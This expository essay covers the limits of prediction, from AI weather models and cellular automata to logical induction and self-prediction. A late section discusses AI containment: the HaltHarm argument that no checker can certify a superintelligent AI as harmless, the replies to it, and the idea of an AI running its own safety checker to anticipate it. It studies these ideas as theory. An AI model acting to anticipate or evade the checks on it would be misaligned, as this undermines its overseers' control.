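*Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past* (Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues, 2026) argues that the same gap in the data explains why AI weather models are so accurate. Their accuracy had been a puzzle because Lorenz and others had doubted that anyone could forecast well from past weather alone. One estimate put the necessary record at 10³⁰ years, whereas AI models learn from about forty years of data.

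Coarse-graining explains this. ERA5 comes from a model with grid boxes about 31 km across, and the AI models train on snapshots of it that are usually 6 to 24 hours apart. These snapshots miss most of the small, fast motions through which errors spread to larger scales, so the AI models do not learn that kind of error growth. They can still learn how clouds affect the large patterns on average, because that effect is visible in the large patterns.

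Hassanzadeh and colleagues tested this idea on Lorenz 96, a simplified model of the atmosphere in which eight slow variables represent the large-scale weather and 256 fast ones represent the small-scale weather. They could compute every variable exactly and choose which ones to leave out of the training data. They trained networks with the same design and error measure, some on the slow variables alone and others on all the variables, with snapshots at three different intervals.

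The networks trained on the complete data at the shortest interval forecast the slow variables about seven times worse than the coarse networks, which were trained on the slow variables alone at the longest interval. But they reproduced the system's real behaviour much more closely, including the fast growth of tiny errors. In the coarse networks, errors in the slow variables grew at only about an eighth of the true rate. By the formula for the Lyapunov time, this slower growth alone would make a forecast last about eight times as long for the same starting error.

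Hassanzadeh and colleagues found a similar trade-off in Pangu-Weather, which has four networks that step forward by 24, 6, 3 or 1 hours. Forecasters normally combine them, using the 24-hour network for as much of the forecast as possible, but the team ran each one by itself. The 24-hour network gave useful forecasts for 9.3 days and the 1-hour network for only 2.0. In the 1-hour network, tiny errors also grew quickly, first at small scales and then at larger ones, somewhat as they do in ICON.

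Another possible explanation for the Pangu-Weather result is that the 1-hour network takes 24 steps to cover a day, and every step can add an error. Kieu (2024), in *Predictability of Global AI Weather Models*, had already found in a simple AI model that one large step to the target time worked better than many small ones. The experiments with Lorenz 96 help separate the two explanations. Networks trained without the fast variables mostly kept the slow error growth even at the shortest interval, so taking more steps was not enough to produce the fast growth.

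Hassanzadeh and colleagues do not claim that the 1-hour network reproduces the true butterfly effect. In physics-based models, errors grow fastest where rain is falling, but the network's errors do not always follow this pattern. The network also produces more variation at the smallest scales than ERA5 contains.

The team also trained a network to predict yesterday's weather from today's, then fed its predictions back in to reach further into the past. Its predictions remained useful for 6.5 days, compared with 9.1 days for a matching network that ran forward. This should be practically impossible, because friction and mixing in the real atmosphere smooth out small differences. A backward calculation has to magnify those differences, which makes any error blow up. The networks avoided this because their training data left out much of the fine detail where the errors would start to grow. When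 the team trained networks on the complete Lorenz 96 data, the backward predictions did blow up.

More detail can worsen the forecasts of a network trained to reproduce every variable, because the network must also predict the fast variables, and its small errors in those spread to the slow ones. More data would never hurt an ideal forecaster, which could ignore whatever did not help. Physics-based models usually gain from more detail because they can calculate clouds and other small processes directly instead of using rough formulas, but their large-scale forecasts improve less and less as the resolution rises.

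### Has the limit moved?

Vonich and Hakim think their hindcasts may be evidence about the atmosphere itself, because GraphCast matched the real weather for a month, not just another run of GraphCast. They argue that no starting state should have made this possible if small-scale errors always ruined the large patterns within two weeks. Perhaps small-scale errors affect the large patterns only weakly, in which case the missing butterfly effect would not necessarily be a defect in AI models.

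But the hindcasts may be so long because errors grow slowly in GraphCast. Vonich and Hakim found that tiny differences in the model double about once a day, and that longer hindcasts needed finer and finer adjustments. This is ordinary chaos, as in pinball, and at that rate each extra day takes about one more binary digit of precision in the starting state.

Chaos also helps the fitting by magnifying small changes. A difference that doubles every day grows about a millionfold in twenty days, so the search may be able to cancel errors that arise weeks later with tiny changes to the starting state. The controller in *Controlling Chaos* also relied on small changes having large effects, but it made its corrections along the way. The fitting makes all its corrections in the starting state, which is possible only because what comes next is already known.

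The two sides also define the limit differently. Traditionally, it is the time two almost identical starting states take to become as different as two randomly chosen ones. Vonich and Hakim define it as the time after which changing the starting state no longer improves the forecast. Both numbers could be right, because a forecast from one carefully chosen starting state might follow the real weather for a month while forecasts from nearly identical states diverge within two weeks.

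Beucler, Neelin and colleagues (2026) are more cautious in their review of the field, *Artificial Intelligence Pathways from Weather to Climate*. They claim that predictability beyond two weeks can arise "within AI models" when researchers optimise the starting state. Current evidence doesn't support a stronger claim. But Hassanzadeh and colleagues point out that much of the evidence for the butterfly effect also comes from computer models, which have their own faults, so a disagreement with them does not prove the AI models wrong.

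Vonich and Hakim suggest running the adjusted starting states in a physics-based model, which would be a good next test. If a forecaster could find such states without knowing the future, that would settle whether the extra weeks of forecast can be used in practice. An agent that has to act today can't use those weeks yet, but it needs neither result to plan for tomorrow.

### What coarse models miss

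Leaving out detail helps predict large-scale quantities, such as the path of a storm system several days ahead, but it can hurt when someone needs that detail. Beucler and colleagues explain that the usual way of scoring forecasts during training pushes models toward blurry forecasts. Suppose a storm might hit either of two towns. A forecast that places a sharp storm over the wrong town is penalized twice, once for the storm it predicted and once for the storm it missed. A forecast of a faint storm spread over both towns scores better, even though neither town will get a faint storm.

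For Typhoon Saola in 2023, the AI models that Beucler and colleagues examined gave broadly realistic tracks for the first few days but predicted the storm's strength poorly. A small additional model, working from the coarse forecast, regained much of the skill in predicting the maximum wind. The coarse forecast evidently contained useful information about local danger even though it did not show the danger directly.

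According to the review, AI models can do worse than physics-based ones when an event breaks records and the training data contain nothing like it. But AI models can learn from similar events in other parts of the world, so a flood that is new to one city may still resemble something in the data. Hassanzadeh and colleagues ask whether the missing small-scale physics partly explains why AI models have trouble with extremes, but they do not have an answer.

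A model that underestimates error growth may also produce overconfident forecasts. Forecasters often run about fifty forecasts from slightly different starting states and use the share that show an event as its probability. Palmer describes how relief agencies now choose a threshold in advance and send food and medicine as soon as the probability of a disaster exceeds it. Suppose early delivery costs $1 million and would prevent $5 million of harm if a flood came. Sending supplies is worthwhile, on average, whenever the chance of a flood is above 20 per cent. If 12 of the 50 forecasts (24 per cent) show a flood, the agency should send supplies. But if the forecasts stay too close together, all fifty may miss the flood, and the agency won't send them.

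This is a modest problem at today's level of measurement error, because Pangu-Weather's forecasts diverge at a mostly realistic rate. It would become more serious if measurements improved so much that the butterfly effect began to limit forecasts.

Lorenz distinguished predicting how the climate will change over time from predicting how it would respond to a particular change, such as a doubling of carbon dioxide. The second kind of prediction gives the statistics of the weather under the new conditions, without having to specify the weather on any given day. Such a prediction is close to what an agent needs when it considers an action, because it compares the world with and without the change.

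Past weather is a poor guide to conditions nobody has observed. Beucler and colleagues therefore want climate models to include causes such as greenhouse gases explicitly, so that researchers can change one and hold the others fixed. They also want the models tested on conditions outside their training data. Hassanzadeh and colleagues expect missing detail to do the most harm in long-term climate models. They cite simplified models that learned from data with some variables left out and failed to reproduce how the system responds to an outside change.

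## A cellular automaton: futures that must be computed step by step

Forecasts of pinball and the weather fail because nobody knows the starting state exactly. A cellular automaton, a grid of cells that all change at once by a fixed rule, avoids this problem. In the simplest kind, the grid is a single row and each cell is either live (1) or dead (0). A forecaster can know the rule and the starting row exactly and calculate without rounding errors. Even so, for some automata, the only way to find a distant state seems to be to compute every state before it.

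In an elementary cellular automaton, a cell's next state depends only on its own state and those of its two neighbours. Three cells have eight possible arrangements, and a rule assigns a 0 or a 1 to each, so there are 2⁸ = 256 possible rules. The physicist Stephen Wolfram numbered them by reading the eight outputs as a binary number. For Rule 90, the outputs are 01011010, which is 64 + 16 + 8 + 2 = 90.

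| Left, centre, right | 111 | 110 | 101 | 100 | 011 | 010 | 001 | 000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule 30 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Rule 90 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Rule 110 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

### A rule with a shortcut

Under Rule 90, a cell is live at the next step if exactly one of its neighbours is live now. Suppose the row starts with a single live cell at position 0. At step 1, the cells at −1 and 1 are live. At step 2, the cells at −2 and 2 are live, but the cell at 0 is dead because both its neighbours were live.

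In effect, every live cell sends a 1 to the left and a 1 to the right, and two 1s that land on the same cell cancel. A cell is therefore live if an odd number of routes lead to it from the starting cell. A route that reaches position x after t steps must go right (t + x)/2 times and left the rest of the time. The number of such routes is the number of ways to choose which steps go right, so

state at step t, position x = C(t, (t + x)/2) mod 2

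when t + x is even, and 0 when it is odd. To reach position 2 at step 6, a route must go right four times out of six. There are C(6, 4) = 15 such routes, an odd number, so the cell is live.

The forecaster can tell whether the number of routes is odd without calculating it. C(n, k) is odd exactly when n has a 1 in every binary place where k has a 1. In binary, 6 is 110 and 4 is 100, so C(6, 4) is odd. One million has twenty binary digits, so she can find the state of any cell at step one million by comparing two numbers of at most twenty binary digits. Running the automaton that far would mean filling in about a trillion cells.

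The shortcut works for any starting row, because she can calculate the pattern that each live cell would produce alone and then combine the patterns, cancelling pairs of 1s. The calculation is especially easy for some steps, such as step 1,024, when a cell is live if exactly one of the two cells 1,024 places away was live at the start.

Rule 90 also spreads small errors widely. If she gets one starting cell wrong, 64 cells will be wrong after 63 steps. But if she knows the starting row exactly, she can forecast perfectly with little computation.

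### Rule 30 and computational irreducibility

Under Rule 30, if a cell or its right neighbour is live, the cell's next state is the opposite of its left neighbour's current state. If both are dead, the cell copies its left neighbour's current state. Starting from a single live cell, the centre cell is live, dead, live, live, live and dead over the first six steps, and its later states look random. The method that worked for Rule 90 fails here because the effect of one live cell depends on which other cells are live, so the forecaster cannot calculate the effects separately and combine them.

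Nobody knows a comparable shortcut for Rule 30, and Wolfram proposed in the 1980s that many such systems have none. A process is **computationally irreducible** if its outcome cannot be found substantially faster than by running it step by step. Wolfram sorted automata into four classes: those that settle into a steady state, those that form repeating or nested patterns, those that look random, and those in which local structures move around and interact in complicated ways. He conjectured from computer experiments that most automata in the last two classes are irreducible.

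In *Coarse-graining of cellular automata, emergence, and the predictability of complex systems* (2006), Israeli and Goldenfeld point out that this idea is somewhat loose. Sorting automata into the four classes is partly a matter of judgement, and it is not always clear how to compare the speed of a calculation on different kinds of computer. Wolfram also allowed that an irreducible system might have some "superficial reducibility", but he drew no sharp line between that and a real shortcut.

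The irreducibility of Rule 30 is still a conjecture. Its random appearance is weak evidence, because Rule 90 also looks random when it starts from a random row, yet Rule 90 has an excellent shortcut for computing later rows.

### Rule 110 as a computer

The evidence is firmer for Rule 110. Under this rule, a dead cell becomes live if its right neighbour is live, and a live cell dies if both its neighbours are live. In 2004, Matthew Cook published a proof that Rule 110 is universal, meaning it can carry out any calculation a computer can, given a suitable starting row.

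Cook's proof uses a cyclic tag system, a very simple machine he invented for the purpose. It has a string of Ys and Ns and a fixed list of other strings. At each step, the machine deletes the first symbol of its string. If that symbol was a Y, it adds the current list entry to the end of the string, and if it was an N, it adds nothing. It then moves to the next entry, returning to the top after the last. Suppose the list is YN, N and the machine starts with Y. It deletes the Y and adds YN, which gives YN. It then deletes the Y and adds N, which gives NN. The next two steps delete both Ns, leaving the string empty.

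*Self-replication and Computational Universality* (2025) divides the proof into two parts. First, some cyclic tag system can simulate a universal Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer that can run any program. Second, Rule 110 can simulate a large class of cyclic tag systems, including a universal one. It does this with gliders, small patterns that drift across a regular background. Some groups of gliders represent the tag system's string, while others repeatedly bring in the entries of its list from the right. An entry joins the string if it meets a Y, but if it meets an N, the collision destroys it.

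*A Concrete View of Rule 110 Computation* (Cook, 2009) gives a recipe for turning any Turing machine into a starting row. The pattern 01101001101000 will eventually appear in the row if and only if the machine halts. No program can decide for every machine whether it halts, so whether this pattern will ever appear is **undecidable**, which means that no single program can answer the question correctly for every starting row.

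But a forecaster can always find the state of a cell at step one million by running the automaton for a million steps. Undecidability does not show that she has to do that much work, and at first there was good reason to think she might not. *Small weakly universal Turing machines* notes that Rule 110 simulates cyclic tag systems quickly, but the method known at the time for simulating a Turing machine with a tag system was exponentially slow. That method recorded the contents of the machine's tape as a tally, which is like writing one million as a million strokes. If the number of automaton steps doubled with each step of the original calculation, a 40-step calculation would take more than a trillion automaton steps. A forecaster who recognised the original calculation could do its 40 steps instead.

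Neary and Woods (2006) closed this gap in *P-completeness of Cellular Automaton Rule 110* by finding a much faster way for Rule 110 to simulate Turing machines. The number of steps Rule 110 needs grows only as a polynomial, such as the square or cube, of the number of steps the Turing machine takes. Predicting t steps of Rule 110 is therefore P-complete.

P is the class of problems an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time. Predicting Rule 110 is in P, because one cell at step t depends on a triangle of about t² earlier cells, and the forecaster can fill them in one by one. A problem in P is **P-complete** if every other problem in P can easily be translated into it. Predicting Rule 110 is P-complete, so a very fast parallel method for it would give one for every problem in P.

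With a processor for each cell, the forecaster can fill in a whole row at once, but a million steps still take a million rounds. NC is the class of problems that a reasonable number of processors can solve in a number of rounds that grows only as a power of the logarithm of the problem's size. For a starting row of two million cells, the logarithm to base 2 is about 21, and its cube is about 9,000. Neary (2008) explains in his thesis, *Small universal Turing machines*, that no method can predict such a system exponentially faster in parallel unless P = NC, in which case every problem in P would have a very fast parallel method. Most computer scientists doubt that P = NC, but nobody has disproved it.

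The theorem does not rule out more limited shortcuts, such as a method that computes a million steps in a thousand rounds or one that works only for certain starting rows. A row of dead cells, for instance, stays dead forever. Israeli and Goldenfeld found a modest saving for every starting row. After a few steps, many patterns can no longer occur in Rule 110, so a table that advances blocks of 21 cells at a time needs only about 3 per cent of its entries. *The Serial Scaling Hypothesis* (2025), which argues that some machine-learning problems need long chains of sequential steps, therefore claims too much when it says that Rule 110 has to be simulated in sequence "without shortcuts".

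Inspecting the parts of a system may not reveal that it is hard to predict. *A repeating sequence of simple rules creates a universal computer* (Noronha, 2026) builds Rule 110 out of three simpler rules. Each rule soon produces a frozen or oscillating pattern when applied to a whole row. Noronha assigned the three rules to the cells in a repeating sequence, so each cell followed a different rule from its neighbours. With the right encoding, three steps of this mixture reproduce one step of Rule 110 exactly. In rows of at least 256 blocks of three cells, between 91 and 100 per cent of random starts eventually settled into behaving like Rule 110.

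### What an exact forecast costs a planner

If part of the world is irreducible, predicting it exactly takes about as many steps as the events themselves. This is true even when the agent knows the starting state perfectly, so better instruments would not reduce the number of steps. The agent needs more computation, which is the second advantage of Laplace's intelligence.

A fast enough computer can still finish a simulation before the events happen. An agent that could simulate an irreducible process a thousand times faster than it happens could forecast a day in about 86 seconds and a year in just under nine hours. But every extra day would take another 86 seconds, whereas with Rule 90, forecasting step one million takes hardly longer than forecasting step one thousand.

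Planning multiplies the computation required, because the agent has to forecast the results of each option. With two options a day for thirty days, there are about a billion possible plans. Even if the agent never simulates the same opening days twice, it must simulate about two billion days, which would take nearly 6,000 years.

Few physical processes could be simulated in detail a thousand times faster than real time. A cubic metre of air contains roughly 2.5 × 10²⁵ molecules. A computer that performs 10¹⁸ operations a second would take more than nine months to do one operation for each molecule.

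An agent that can wait and respond to what happens, like the driver at the junction, does not have to do this step-by-step computation. Even when it must commit in advance, it may not need to know the state of every cell.

### Coarser rules

Wolfram argued that irreducible systems are common in nature, which might suggest that physicists should give up on solvable theories and run simulations instead. Israeli and Goldenfeld, in *On computational irreducibility and the predictability of complex physical systems* (2004), replied that this conclusion assumes people want infinitely precise predictions. *Prediction* (2010) illustrates their point with the air in an office. Each molecule's path becomes unpredictable after a few collisions, but anyone who knows the amount of air in the room and its temperature can calculate the pressure without tracking individual molecules.

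Israeli and Goldenfeld tried to find similar large-scale laws for all 256 elementary rules. They divided the row into blocks of N cells, replaced each block with one coarse cell, and looked for a rule for the coarse cells. For every starting row, running the original automaton for N steps and then replacing the blocks had to give exactly the same result as replacing the blocks first and running the coarse rule for one step.

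Rule 146, for example, produces patterns that look random. Israeli and Goldenfeld replaced each block of three cells with one coarse cell, which was live only if all three were live. The coarse cells follow Rule 128, under which a cell stays live only if it and both its neighbours are live. This works because, in Rule 146, three live cells in a row can come only from five live cells in a row. A solid stretch of live cells therefore loses one cell at each end at every step. The forecaster can work out that a stretch of 300 will disappear after 150 steps without running the automaton. She learns nothing about the random-looking patterns elsewhere, because they all appear as dead cells in the coarse row.

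They succeeded with 240 of the 256 rules. The 16 failures were Rules 30, 45, 106 and 154, together with the versions of each made by swapping left and right, live and dead cells, or both. So nobody has managed to coarse-grain Rule 30 in this way, and it is the standard example of a rule with no known shortcut.

*An Improved Algorithm for Coarse-Graining Cellular Automata* (Song and Grochow, 2020) confirms 236 of Israeli and Goldenfeld's 240 rules and does not contradict the other four. Song and Grochow searched every block size up to seven cells for coarse rules that were themselves elementary. With blocks of seven, there are about 3.4 × 10³⁸ ways to turn blocks into live or dead coarse cells, and testing them all at a millisecond each would take about 10²⁸ years. Their method discards large groups of candidates at once and runs on a laptop. It found a coarse rule for all but 20 rules: the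 16 outside the 240 and four more, which they presume need larger blocks. Israeli and Goldenfeld also allowed coarse cells with more than two states, which might account for some of the difference.

No one knows whether the remaining 16 can be coarse-grained. Israeli and Goldenfeld suspect that they failed only because they lacked computing power, and their experiments with randomly chosen rules suggest that almost every automaton has a coarse description at a large enough scale. But Song and Grochow found no new pairs of rules when they increased the block size from six to seven.

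The figure of 240 overstates how predictable the automata are, because it includes rules that were already simple, and some of the coarse rules carry almost no information. *Prediction* reports that even Rule 110 becomes "relatively simple and predictable" under the right coarse-graining. In Israeli and Goldenfeld's example, a coarse cell is live if a block of five cells is 01010, and every coarse cell is dead from the next step on, because Rule 110 never produces that pattern. They themselves call this behaviour trivial. Their other coarse versions of Rule 110 merge a few block patterns that lead to the same future, which saves some work but leaves the automaton as complicated as before.

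Israeli and Goldenfeld's 2006 paper has a better example, a universal automaton with 14 states per cell designed by Albert and Culik. The design leaves some entries in the rule table blank. When Israeli and Goldenfeld filled these in so that the cell kept its state, they found a coarse version with four states in which nothing ever changes. This coarse version correctly predicts where three kinds of lasting structure will remain, although the automaton can carry out any calculation in between.

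Coarse-graining can discard two kinds of detail. Some differences between blocks soon vanish, so omitting them loses nothing about the long-term future. Others have effects that spread. In Rule 146, replacing one block with another can change the fine pattern over an ever wider area, but if both blocks count as dead, the coarse row is the same at every step with either block. The coarse rule therefore doesn't help an agent that cares about the fine pattern.

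The agent also cannot use just any coarse description. Israeli and Goldenfeld found that a system allows only certain ones, though there may be several. In Rule 184, a simple model of traffic, a live cell is a car that moves right whenever the next cell is empty. Replacing each pair of cells with the number of cars in it gives a coarse rule with three states, which predicts where the jams will be but not the exact position of each car. This would be enough for the driver on her way to the airport, but she would need the original rule to know whether a particular car would reach the bridge before her.

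### Betting on a computation nobody has run

An agent may have to act on the result of a long calculation that has no known shortcut or useful coarse version. It would then want a probability for the result, such as a 50 per cent chance that the centre cell of Rule 30 will be live at step one trillion. *Inductive Coherence* (Garrabrant, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2016) explains that under the usual theory of probability, a fully consistent set of probabilities gives every provable statement a probability of one. The cell's state can be proved by running Rule 30 for a trillion steps, so the only consistent probabilities are 0 and 1. To find out which is right, the agent would have to do the calculation it was trying to avoid.

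*Logical Induction* (2016), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, proposes a standard for sensible beliefs in this situation and an algorithm that meets it. A shorter version, *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2017), explains the idea in terms of shares. Each mathematical statement has a share that is worth $1 if the statement is true and nothing if it is false. If the algorithm gives a statement a probability of 50 per cent, it will buy or sell the share for 50 cents. Its prices count as a **logical inductor** if, roughly speaking, no trader with limited possible losses and a polynomial-time strategy can make unlimited profits over time.

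Suppose the algorithm sets prices for a long series of statements, each saying that the centre cell of Rule 30 is live at some distant step. About half of the statements are true, and there is no fast way to predict which. If the algorithm kept its price at 60 cents a share, a trader could sell it one share of each statement. He would receive 60 cents per share and pay out $1 whenever the statement was true, for an average profit of 10 cents. He would make about $100 after a thousand statements, and his profits would keep growing. To prevent this, the prices have to approach 50 cents.

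With Rule 90, the algorithm can do better. Starting from a single live cell, the centre cell is dead at every later step. A trader that exploited this pattern could profit from any price that stayed above zero, so the price of "the centre cell is live" must approach zero, and it can do so even for steps that the algorithm has not had time to compute. According to *Logical Induction*, a logical inductor learns any pattern of truth and falsehood that a polynomial-time program can generate, and learns to use suitable statistics where statements look random.

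An agent can use such a probability in planning like any other. Suppose an action gains $3 if the Rule 30 cell is live and loses $1 if it is dead. If the probability of each is 50 per cent, the action is worth $1 on average, so the agent should take it. If the agent ran the calculation first, it would act only when the cell was live and gain $1.50 on average. Knowing the answer is worth the extra 50 cents, so if the calculation costs more than that, the agent should act without it.

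The guarantee applies only in the long run. A trader who limits his losses can make only a limited profit from any finite number of bad prices, so an algorithm could set absurd prices for its first million days and still meet the standard. The standard doesn't specify how long an agent must wait before it can trust a particular price, or guarantee that the algorithm will produce a trustworthy one faster than the agent could run the calculation itself.

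## A machine that does the opposite of what is predicted

A forecast doesn't change a storm's path or the rows that Rule 30 produces, but some things do react to forecasts. The simplest example is a machine that reads a forecast of its own next move and does the opposite.

A box has a lamp on top and a slot in the side. Just before noon, a forecaster puts in a card that says "on" or "off", her forecast of the lamp's state at noon. The box leaves the lamp off if the card says "on" and switches it on if the card says "off". Whichever card she puts in will be wrong, even if she knows every wire in the box and has unlimited computing power.

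She can still know what the lamp will do. Once she has put in the "on" card, she can write down that the lamp will be off and keep the note in her pocket. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019), a survey of the problems facing agents that are part of their own environment, draws the same conclusion about a person who does the opposite of whatever a predictor tells him. The predictor must either be inaccurate or withhold its prediction from him. The survey also describes a mapmaker who wants to draw the final route of an unfinished road. If the construction team sees her map and deliberately builds the road elsewhere, no map she shows them can be right.

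### From the lamp to the halting problem

Keeping the forecast secret does not help if the machine can work it out. Alan Turing's 1930s proof about the **halting problem** depends on this. The problem is to determine, for any program and any input, whether the program will eventually stop or run forever.

In its modern form, the proof begins by supposing that someone has written a checker, H, that always answers this question correctly. A programmer then uses H to build another program, D. D takes the text of a program and runs H to check whether that program would halt when given its own text as input. D then loops forever if H outputs "halts" and stops if H outputs "runs forever".

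When D receives its own text as input, it runs H to predict whether D itself will halt. If H outputs "halts", D runs forever, and if H outputs "runs forever", D halts. H is wrong either way, so no checker can always be right. D works like the box with the lamp, except that D contains its own copy of the forecaster.

If H answers "halts" for D, anyone who knows this can tell that D will run forever, so the proof does not produce a program that nobody can predict. A better checker could get D right, but a programmer could use that checker to build a new program that it gets wrong.

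Henry Gordon Rice extended the result in 1953. **Rice's theorem** concerns what a program computes, meaning the output, if any, that it gives for each input. If a property of what programs compute holds for some programs and not for others, no program can correctly decide, for every program, whether the property holds.

Suppose, for example, that a checker could tell whether any program squares the number it receives. To find out whether a program T halts, a programmer could write a new program that runs T, ignores the result and then squares its input. The new program squares numbers if T halts and gives no output if T runs forever. The checker would therefore solve the halting problem, which is impossible.

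Rice's theorem does not apply to a program's text or running time. Anyone can count the lines in a program, or run it on a given input for a thousand steps to see whether it finishes by then.

### Can a program check whether an AI is harmful?

*Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2021) uses the same construction to argue that nobody can guarantee that a superintelligent machine is safe. The paper imagines a checker that decides, for any program and input, whether running the program would harm humans. A control system would then run the program only if the checker found it harmless.

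To show that this checker cannot exist, they described a program called HaltHarm. It first runs another program, T, which has no contact with the outside world. If T finishes, HaltHarm carries out an instruction that harms people. HaltHarm is therefore harmful exactly when T halts, so a checker that could always tell whether a program is harmful would solve the halting problem, which no program can do.

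To apply this to AI, Alfonseca and colleagues assumed that a superintelligent machine can simulate any program on any input and can take at least one harmful action. They concluded that no algorithm can solve the containment problem in every case. The paper describes Rice's theorem too broadly, as covering any non-trivial property of a program, but the HaltHarm proof does not depend on that description.

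The earlier version, *Superintelligence cannot be contained* (2016), claimed that containment is impossible in principle. The published paper limits the claim to "total containment". It adds that approximate methods exist for other problems of this kind, so in the best case a checker could make the error rate as small as its users liked, but never zero.

*Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021), from the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in Cambridge, accepts the theorem but points out that engineers want to check particular programs, not every possible one. A program that prints "I am not dangerous" and stops is easy to predict. Similarly, no procedure can prove or disprove every mathematical statement, but people can still prove Pythagoras' theorem.

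Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum use calculators to make the same point in an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum. Manufacturers build reliable calculators even though no program can decide, for every program, whether that program behaves like a calculator. Such a general test is impossible because someone could write a program that gives correct sums only if some other program halts.

Designers can also choose programs that are easier to check. CSER argues that an AI could surpass humans at every task people routinely face without running arbitrary programs as part of its own operation. Alfonseca and colleagues had rejected this kind of restriction because they thought existing methods of proving programs correct work only for very limited programs. They expected a superintelligent machine to use a general programming language and take the state of the world as its input.

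But some programs written in a general programming language can still be checked. Alfonseca and colleagues note that a person with pencil and paper can follow the steps of any program. Yet what that person does next rarely depends on whether an arbitrary program halts. Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum agree that the theorem does not apply if an AI's harmful behaviour does not depend on such programs. However, they think that designers have to show that this condition holds, and that there is not yet a promising way to do so for highly intelligent systems.

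A practical checker could also answer "don't know", and the control system could refuse to run any program that the checker had not approved. The system would refuse some harmless programs, but it could stop all the harmful ones without contradicting the theorem. Refusing every program would also stop the harmful ones, so the difficulty is approving enough programs for the system to be useful.

A time limit also changes the problem. In the setting of the proof, someone can find out whether a program will carry out the harmful instruction within a million steps by simulating a million steps. Even without a time limit, the question is decidable for a real computer because its memory is limited. A computer with 300 bits of memory and no new input has about 2 × 10⁹⁰ possible states, so within that many steps it must either stop or return to an earlier state, after which it repeats itself forever.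 Simulating that many steps would take far too long in practice.

Very simple machines can run for a surprisingly long time before they stop. Alfonseca and colleagues mention a Turing machine with five working states that halts after 47,176,870 steps, and another with six that halts after more than 10³⁶⁵³⁴ steps. They explain that a method for deciding whether machines halt may exist for any given machine size, but the methods must become more complex without limit as the machines get bigger.

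Asking only whether a program will finish within a time limit does not guarantee a quick answer either. Suppose a checker takes at most half a million steps to decide whether a program will finish within a million. A program can run this checker on itself and then do the opposite, stopping at once if the checker says it will not finish in time and running past the limit otherwise. The checker is wrong about this program, so a checker that is always right must sometimes take roughly as long as the program it is checking.

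These arguments treat harm as easier to recognise than it usually is. In HaltHarm, harm is a labelled instruction, and the checker only has to determine whether the program will reach it. In a chemical plant, the same command to open a valve might be harmless one day and deadly the next, so the checker would need to model the plant as well as the program. CSER acknowledges that complex programs can have unintended consequences even when their behaviour is predictable in principle, and considers this a major source of risk.

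### A forecaster inside the world it predicts

So far, the checker has been separate from the program it was checking, but an agent making plans is not separate from the world it tries to predict, because its memory and calculations are part of that world.

Demski and Garrabrant observe that an agent cannot fit a complete model of itself inside its own head. To see why, suppose a world consists of ten switches, four of which are the agent's memory. The world has 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible states, but the memory has only 2⁴ = 16. Each state of the memory can stand for one complete description of the world, so the agent's description can be correct in at most 16 of the world's 1,024 states. In general, if there are N switches and M of them are memory, the description can be correct in at most one of every 2ᴺ⁻ᴹ states.

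The agent can do better if the world has patterns. If the other six switches always matched one switch in the memory, only 16 states would be possible, and the memory could represent them all. Coarse-graining also helps. The number of outside switches that are on can take only seven values, so the agent always has enough memory to record it.

An agent can know its own rules, because a program can include its own text, but it generally can't store the complete current state of itself and everything else.

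*Physical limits of inference* (Wolpert, 2007) proves a limit that more memory would not remove. The proof covers any physical device that someone can set up to answer a yes-or-no question about the universe, such as a forecasting computer, a measuring instrument, or a scientist together with either one. A device can infer the answer to a question if some way of setting it up guarantees that its answer will be correct.

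Let Y be the device's answer, with 1 for yes and −1 for no, and let Γ be the true answer. To infer Γ, the device needs a setup that guarantees Y = Γ. If the question is "Will the device answer no?", the true answer is always the opposite of the device's answer, so Γ = −Y. The device would then need Y = −Y, which neither 1 nor −1 satisfies. Every device therefore has at least one question that it cannot be sure to answer correctly.

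Such a question can look like an ordinary one about the future. Suppose a computer in a fully predictable universe will display its answer at noon. Wolpert takes every possible state of the universe at noon in which the display says "yes" and works out what each would become by some later time. Someone then asks the computer whether the universe will be outside that set of later states. The question does not mention the computer, but the correct answer is "yes" exactly when the display says "no".

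Wolpert's proof does not rely on chaos, quantum physics or the speed of the computer. It would hold even if the machine were more powerful than any Turing machine, or if someone had programmed the correct answer into it. It also applies to questions about the past. His earlier paper, *On the computational capabilities of physical systems part I*, applies the argument to people, alone or in groups, using any computers.

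Wolpert says Laplace was wrong in this limited sense. But for any particular quantity, some possible device can infer it, and Wolpert acknowledges that the impossible questions often do not matter. For example, a weather forecaster does not need to know whether her computer will give the wrong answer to a question about its own display.

Two agents trying to predict each other face a related limit. Wolpert proved that two devices cannot each infer the other's answer if setting up one doesn't restrict how the other can be set up. If they could, someone could set up the first device so that its answer always matched the second's, and the second so that its answer was always the opposite of the first's. The two answers would then have to be both the same and different. If two AIs are independent in this way, at least one of them cannot reliably predict the other.

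Philosophers had argued for limits on self-prediction long before Wolpert. In a 1960 article on free choice, Donald MacKay claimed that a prediction of a person's future cannot account for the effect of that person learning it. Karl Popper similarly argued that self-prediction is impossible, using the idea of two "structurally identical predictors".

Wolpert criticises both MacKay and Popper in a footnote to *Physical limits of inference*. He thinks MacKay's claim contradicts well-established engineering, because control systems can plan for the effects of information they will receive later. He dismisses some of Popper's statements, including the idea of structurally identical predictors, as "formally meaningless". His reply to MacKay counts against the general claim, since a forecaster who knows how people will respond to her forecast can often allow for their response, although she can't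 do this for the box with the lamp.

Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum use self-prediction to argue that even a checker for one particular AI may be impossible. Their premise is that no intelligent system can know the result of its own deliberation with certainty before it has deliberated. Suppose a checker could predict with certainty whether an AI will behave safely. The checker would have to be simpler than the AI, so a sufficiently intelligent AI could run it on itself and learn the result of its deliberation in advance. This contradicts the premise, so they conclude that such a checker cannot exist.

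They offer no proof of the premise, only the intuition that a decision depends on weighing the reasons for and against it. They also consider three ways around the problem. The first two are to make the checker more complex than the AI without making it intelligent, and to prevent the AI from running the checker. They find neither very promising. The third is to accept probabilities instead of certainty. They admit that the argument does not rule this out, because people often predict their own choices with confidence. For example, someone can be fairly sure they will not have ice cream for dinner without thinking about it in detail.

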